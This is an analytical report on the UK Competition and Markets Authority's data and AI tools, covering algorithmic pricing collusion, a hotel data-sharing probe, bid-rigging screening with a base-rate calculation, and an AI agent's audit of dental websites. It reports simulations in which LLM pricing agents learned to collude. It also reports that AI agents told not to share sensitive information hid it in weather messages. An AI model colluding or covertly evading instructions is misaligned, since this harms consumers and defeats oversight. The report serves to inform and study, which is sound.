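| Predictable algorithms | Each firm's software follows price rises and punishes price cuts, so rivals learn not to compete | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice (informal coordination) |
| Self-learning systems | AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate by themselves | Uncertain if no person agreed or intended to coordinate |

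The CMA has already dealt with the first route. In 2016 it found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. It may be able to address the last two routes through a market investigation, which lets it remedy a problem in a market without proving that firms reached an understanding.

Much of the evidence on self-learning systems comes from simulations. Croxson and her co-author cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as pricing agents. The agents competed in simulated markets over repeated rounds. Repetition matters because a seller that cuts its price in one round can expect its rivals to react in the next. The agents ended up charging more than the competitive price,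 and the results depended on how the researchers worded the prompts.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that the risk falls when there are more agents and when they differ more from each other. Both results can be right, because two sellers using the same model may drift towards high prices while a dozen using different models may not. But if many real sellers rent their pricing software from the same few suppliers, a market with a dozen sellers could have much less variety than it seems to. The post also cites two studies of real markets, covering German petrol stations and online retail, and says that researchers haven't reached a consensus.

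The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how different prompts affect results and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Another experiment in the post suggests that such instructions may not be enough. Researchers told AI agents not to share sensitive information directly, and the agents learned to hide it in harmless-looking messages about the weather.

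The CMA offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Firms that confess can receive lighter treatment, and the CMA has extended this leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives work only if someone knows about the collusion, which may not be the case if self-learning systems coordinate by themselves.

A current investigation into hotels concerns the second route. The CMA suspects that Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar, and is investigating all four companies. The Caterer's *Hilton, IHG and Marriott under CMA investigation for information sharing* reports that STR combines data from 90,000 hotels in more than 190 countries so that hotels can compare their performance. The CMA accepts that such tools can lower costs and even increase competition,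 but it is concerned that a hotel that knows more about its rivals' plans has less reason to compete hard.

The CMA opened the case on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 2 March. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) schedules information gathering to August. By June the agency hadn't decided whether it had enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, its formal accusation that a firm has broken the law. Osborne Clarke sees the case as a sign that the CMA will act when data platforms pass pricing information between rivals.

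Sharing the information can be illegal by itself, so the investigation doesn't depend on STR having set anyone's room prices. If the hotels had instead used separate AI systems that learned to keep prices high without sharing any confidential data, the CMA would find it much harder to show that they had broken the law.

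## What tools does it use to monitor markets, and how reliable are they?

The CMA has mostly learned about suspected breaches from other people, such as customers who complain or cartel members who confess in return for leniency, so it misses a lot of harm that nobody reports. Hunt thought the DaTA unit could help to change this, because many problems leave traces in data. Misleading website designs are publicly visible, for example, so software could check thousands of sites for them without waiting for a complaint. Since 2020 the CMA has built a series of such tools, but it has published very little about how often they are wrong.

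### Complaints, reviews and resale prices

The first large tool still relied on complaints. In March 2020, as lockdown caused price spikes and cancelled holidays, the CMA's Covid taskforce put a complaints form online. The form used free text boxes so that it wouldn't limit what people could report. It received more than 5,000 complaints a week for several weeks, and over 15,000 in the busiest week, far more than staff could read.

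The unit built a data pipeline to sort the complaints. After the text was cleaned, one set of language-processing models identified the products people were complaining about, and another model, trained on hand-labelled examples, assigned each business to an industry. The taskforce got a report at least once a week on the firms and markets that worried people most. Hunt says this led directly to several consumer enforcement cases, and that the CMA could check that complaints had fallen after it intervened. The fall is weak evidence that the interventions worked, since complaints about cancelled holidays would have dropped anyway as firms cleared their backlogs. Hunt doesn't say how often the models misread a complaint. A modest error rate probably wouldn't have mattered much, because the taskforce was looking for firms with large numbers of complaints and could read some of those complaints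 before opening a case.

The CMA can collect evidence itself through web scraping. In the simplest example, the CMA had ordered payday lenders to link to a price comparison website from their own sites. The unit wrote code to look for the link, and the CMA wrote to the firms that didn't have one. A person can confirm this kind of result in seconds by looking at the site.

Fake reviews are much harder to identify. The unit scraped reviews from several platforms and looked for suspicious patterns to help decide which companies to investigate in depth. This work probably contributed to the Google and Amazon cases. An outsider can rarely prove that a particular review is fake, because the best evidence, such as a payment to the reviewer, isn't public. The unit therefore had no easy way to measure its accuracy. Staff did learn the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods, however, and could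 then question platforms about theirs.

Another tool looks for resale price maintenance, where a supplier stops shops from selling its products below a minimum price. It scrapes prices, searches for suspicious patterns and shows them to case officers. For example, every shop might charge the same price for a brand and never discount it. Shops that simply copy each other's prices would produce much the same pattern, so the officers need other evidence, such as emails from the supplier.

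### Software for handling cases

The unit also built software for the CMA's own casework. Its cloud computing platform, LEDA (short for "LEDA is an Environment for Data Analysis"), stores the data that the CMA obtains and took in more than 160 terabytes in three years. LEDA keeps each case's data separate and deletes expired data automatically.

The Evidence Submission Portal processes documents from merging firms. It rejects files in the wrong format and prepares the rest for the CMA's commercial document-review software. With the portal, case teams could start reading after one day instead of four. The CMA could previously handle a few hundred thousand documents in a case, but it took in more than seven million for the proposed merger of the chip companies Nvidia and Arm.

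These are the clearest gains Hunt reports from any of the unit's tools, though he complains that its longer projects had moved too slowly. They are also relatively easy to verify, because staff soon notice if documents fail to load. By 2022 the unit was adding riskier features, including one that estimates how likely a document is to discuss competition. If the estimate is wrong, a reviewer may skip something important. Hunt mentions good feedback from users but gives no error rates.

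### Rigged bids

Bid rigging is a form of cartel in which suppliers secretly decide who will win a contract. In a common version, called cover bidding, the other firms submit bids they intend to lose. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes a demolition and asbestos case in which one firm sent a rival its pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". It told another rival to go 10 to 12% above. The CMA fined ten firms more than £60 million in that case.

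An official who handles only one of these tenders may see nothing wrong, because a cover bid can look complete and professional. Someone who can compare hundreds of tenders is more likely to notice that the same firms keep losing by similar margins, or that several firms seem to take turns winning. Screening software searches for such patterns and for features of a market that make collusion easier, such as a small number of suppliers who bid against each other repeatedly. Brazil's system checks for shared wording in rival bids and examines the files' metadata, which can show who created a document. The CMA doesn't list the patterns its own tool looks for. Firms could use such a list to avoid detection.

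The CMA's interest in screening is older than the DaTA unit. The CMA's *Screening for cartels tool for procurers* (2017) offered procurement staff free software to run on their own data. The CMA had developed the software with the data company Spend Network. By 2022, according to Hunt, the CMA was also starting to use BidViewer, a tool that the Danish competition authority built. Later, the CMA developed its own Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT). The CMA doesn't name the team that built BRIT, but it was probably the DTI directorate, because the agency's data scientists work there.

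DLA Piper's *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid-rigging in public procurement* (2025) reports that the CMA announced a trial of the tool in January 2025 and Cardell said the pilot had already succeeded with one government department. By September 2026 the CMA was also working with other public bodies, and its pilots covered the departments responsible for education, justice, and work and pensions. The CMA said the pilots had "begun to generate live enforcement leads", which Cardell (2026) described as "promising" in the blog post *Rigged bids, real costs*.

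Neither source gives the number of leads or says that BRIT has led to a formal investigation. The CMA has an open case, begun in December 2024, about roofing work at schools that were eligible for a Department for Education fund, but it doesn't attribute the case to BRIT.

The main obstacle is missing data. The government's central platform publishes the winner of each contract but not the losing bids, and departments often don't store those in a form that software can read. Without the losing bids, BRIT can check how often each firm wins, but it can't detect that a firm's rivals always bid 10% more. Departments also hold their data separately, which hides cartels that operate across several departments. The CMA wants the government to make public bodies record every bid in a machine-readable format.

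Better data would help, though perhaps not dramatically. South Korea has run a screening system since 2006, and it now collects data, including failed bids, from 1,042 public bodies. Over the past eight years it has helped to identify only ten bid-rigging cases, which is still useful because a single case can involve many contracts.

### Does the £1 billion estimate add up?

To argue for this investment, the CMA estimates that rigged bids could cost taxpayers £1 billion a year. It assumes that rigging affects 2% of £400 billion of public procurement and raises the cost by 20%. But 2% of £400 billion is £8 billion, and 20% of that is £1.6 billion. If the 20% is a mark-up on the competitive price, the overcharge is a sixth of the £8 billion, or about £1.3 billion.

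The CMA may have made an allowance for contracts that firms don't compete for. It cites a National Audit Office estimate that about two-thirds of major departments' spending involved some competition, and two-thirds of £1.6 billion is close to £1.1 billion. But the CMA's higher estimate of £3.5 billion doesn't fit this explanation. The CMA says it reached that figure by raising the affected share from 2% to 5% and keeping its other assumptions, which should multiply £1 billion by 2.5 to give £2.5 billion. Generous rounding could account for the difference if the lower figure was £1.4 billion before rounding, since 2.5 times £1.4 billion is £3.5 billion.

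The bigger uncertainty is the 2%, which is the CMA's assumption. The CMA calls it conservative and acknowledges that nobody has a reliable figure for the UK.

### How many flags would be correct?

If rigging is as rare as the CMA assumes, even an accurate screen will mostly flag honest firms. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and that a screen correctly classifies 90% of both the rigged and the clean tenders. It would flag 18 rigged tenders and 98 clean ones.

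| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All tenders | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags (about 16%) are correct. The screen would still be useful, because investigators could examine 116 tenders instead of 1,000 and would find most of the rigged ones. But they would need much more evidence before accusing anyone. For half the flags to be correct, the screen would have to clear about 98% of the honest tenders.

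The same reasoning applies to *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), which the CMA cites as evidence of widespread collusion. The study applied a model trained on proven cartels to about 3.3 million contracts from seven European countries, not including the UK, and found patterns associated with collusion in around a third of them. If 5% of the contracts were rigged, which is the CMA's higher assumption, at most 15% of those with suspicious patterns could be rigged. Either rigging in those countries is far more common than the CMA assumes for the UK, or most of the suspicious contracts were not rigged.

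The CMA also says that Spain's competition authority has reported a "classification success rate" of at least 90% for its screening models. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test cases were rigged. In the hypothetical example, a screen that never flagged anything would classify 98% of the tenders correctly.

Three measures are more informative: precision, the share of flags that are correct (16% in the example); recall, the share of rigged tenders that the screen flags (90%); and the false-positive rate, the share of clean tenders that it flags (10%). Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026) report in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* that competition agencies have begun to publish such figures, which they almost never did before. Neither the CMA's paper nor Cardell's post gives any of these figures for BRIT.

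Measuring BRIT's accuracy would be difficult. The CMA has completed only seven bid-rigging cases since 2014, which gives it few confirmed examples to test against, and it can't be sure that a tender with no flag is clean. It could still publish how many flags its investigators have followed up and how many they have dropped, which wouldn't help firms evade the tool. The CMA itself recommends that the government track leads, referrals and investigations if it expands screening.

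### AI agents that look for consumer-law breaches

The CMA has also started to use AI agents for its own monitoring. In the March 2026 post that Croxson co-wrote about pricing algorithms, the CMA said it was using them to identify possible breaches of consumer law "across the economy" and to decide where enforcement would do most good. It was also screening for collusion between algorithms. The CMA didn't explain in the post which websites the agents visit, what they look for or how often staff reject their findings.

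In the next sentence, the CMA mentions its first investigations under its new consumer powers, which cover eight businesses, and the advisory letters it sent to 100 others. It doesn't say how many of these firms, if any, the agents found.

By October 2026, the CMA had settled seven of the eight cases it opened in November 2025, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). The three most recent settlements, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, brought more than £6 million in penalties and over £440,000 for customers. Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, doesn't mention AI agents in connection with the cases. Even if agents found the eight firms, the settlements would be a poor test of the agents' accuracy, because staff had presumably discarded the weaker leads before opening any case.

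### An AI agent reads 8,373 dental websites

More is known about an agent that the CMA used in its study of private dentistry. In May 2026 the CMA reviewed the websites of 8,373 dental practices across the UK, and it published the results that November with its interim report. *Most practices already publish their price* (Matanie, 2026) summarises them. The review found a price list on 83% of the sites. Where lists included crowns, fillings and other complex treatments, 70 to 77% gave only a minimum ("from") price.

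The CMA also compared prices within eight local areas, one urban and one rural in each UK nation. *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) cites Preston as an example of how much prices vary. The lowest listed price for a white filling there ranged from £80 to £223 between practices.

An AI agent gathered the data "using a human-in-the-loop process", according to Appendix C of the interim report, quoted in *CMA criticised for using AI to obtain figures around private fees* (Borland, 2026). This means that people supervised or checked the agent's work. Staff "manually verified" the highest and lowest prices in each area. The CMA accepts that the data contains some measurement error, as any large audit does, but considers it robust enough to support its analysis.

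Some dentists disagreed. Eddie Crouch, who chairs the British Dental Association, called the information "potentially rubbish" and said the CMA had presented the figures as fact while advising caution about them. Simon Thackeray, president of the British Association of Private Dentistry, had tried a similar task, asking an AI agent to compare his practice's prices with those of others nearby. It reported that his site didn't show any, but when he asked again, it found them on the page marked "fees". It then made the same mistake with a competitor's site. Thackeray wanted to know whether the CMA had run its search several times to pick up prices it missed at first. Borland's article doesn't include an answer.

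Victoria Holden, the same association's president-elect, thought the method was sensible. She said that reviewing that many sites by hand would be impractical, and that the CMA had checked prices and been open about the limitations. She wanted dentists to engage with the findings instead of dismissing them because of how the CMA had collected them.

Thackeray's experience shows that an agent can miss a price list, but he was probably using a different system from the CMA's, and two errors don't establish how often this happens. Checking the highest and lowest prices catches false extremes, such as a filling that the agent recorded at £80 when the site listed it at £180, but it doesn't catch prices the agent never found. How much a missed price matters depends on the finding. It does little to weaken the CMA's argument about local price ranges, because if both ends of the Preston range are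 correct, any missing price either falls between them or makes the true range wider.

Those ranges also have a weakness that has little to do with AI. The Preston figures are starting prices, and practices may include different things in them. In Aberdeen, a first consultation cost between £45 and £123, and the CMA accepts that such gaps may reflect differences in the treatment offered. Matanie points out that the more expensive appointment might be longer and include X-rays.

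The claim that one practice in six publishes no prices is more vulnerable to error, because every price list the agent missed would make the problem look worse. If it missed 5% of lists, for example, the true share of practices without one would be about one in eight. Checking the extreme prices couldn't reveal this, since a site with no recorded price has nothing to check. Staff would need to visit a random sample of the roughly 1,400 sites that the agent marked as having no list and count how many had one. The CMA's human checks may have included this, but the phrase "human-in-the-loop" is too vague to tell.

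The accuracy of the review matters because the CMA could still recommend major changes to the market. According to its *Private dental services market study* (2026), it is taking comments on the interim report until 17 December 2026 and plans to publish the final report by March 2027. Besides the website data, the study uses the CMA's estimate that prices at large dental groups rose by 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, and internal documents in which some of those groups discuss raising their prices towards those of nearby practices.
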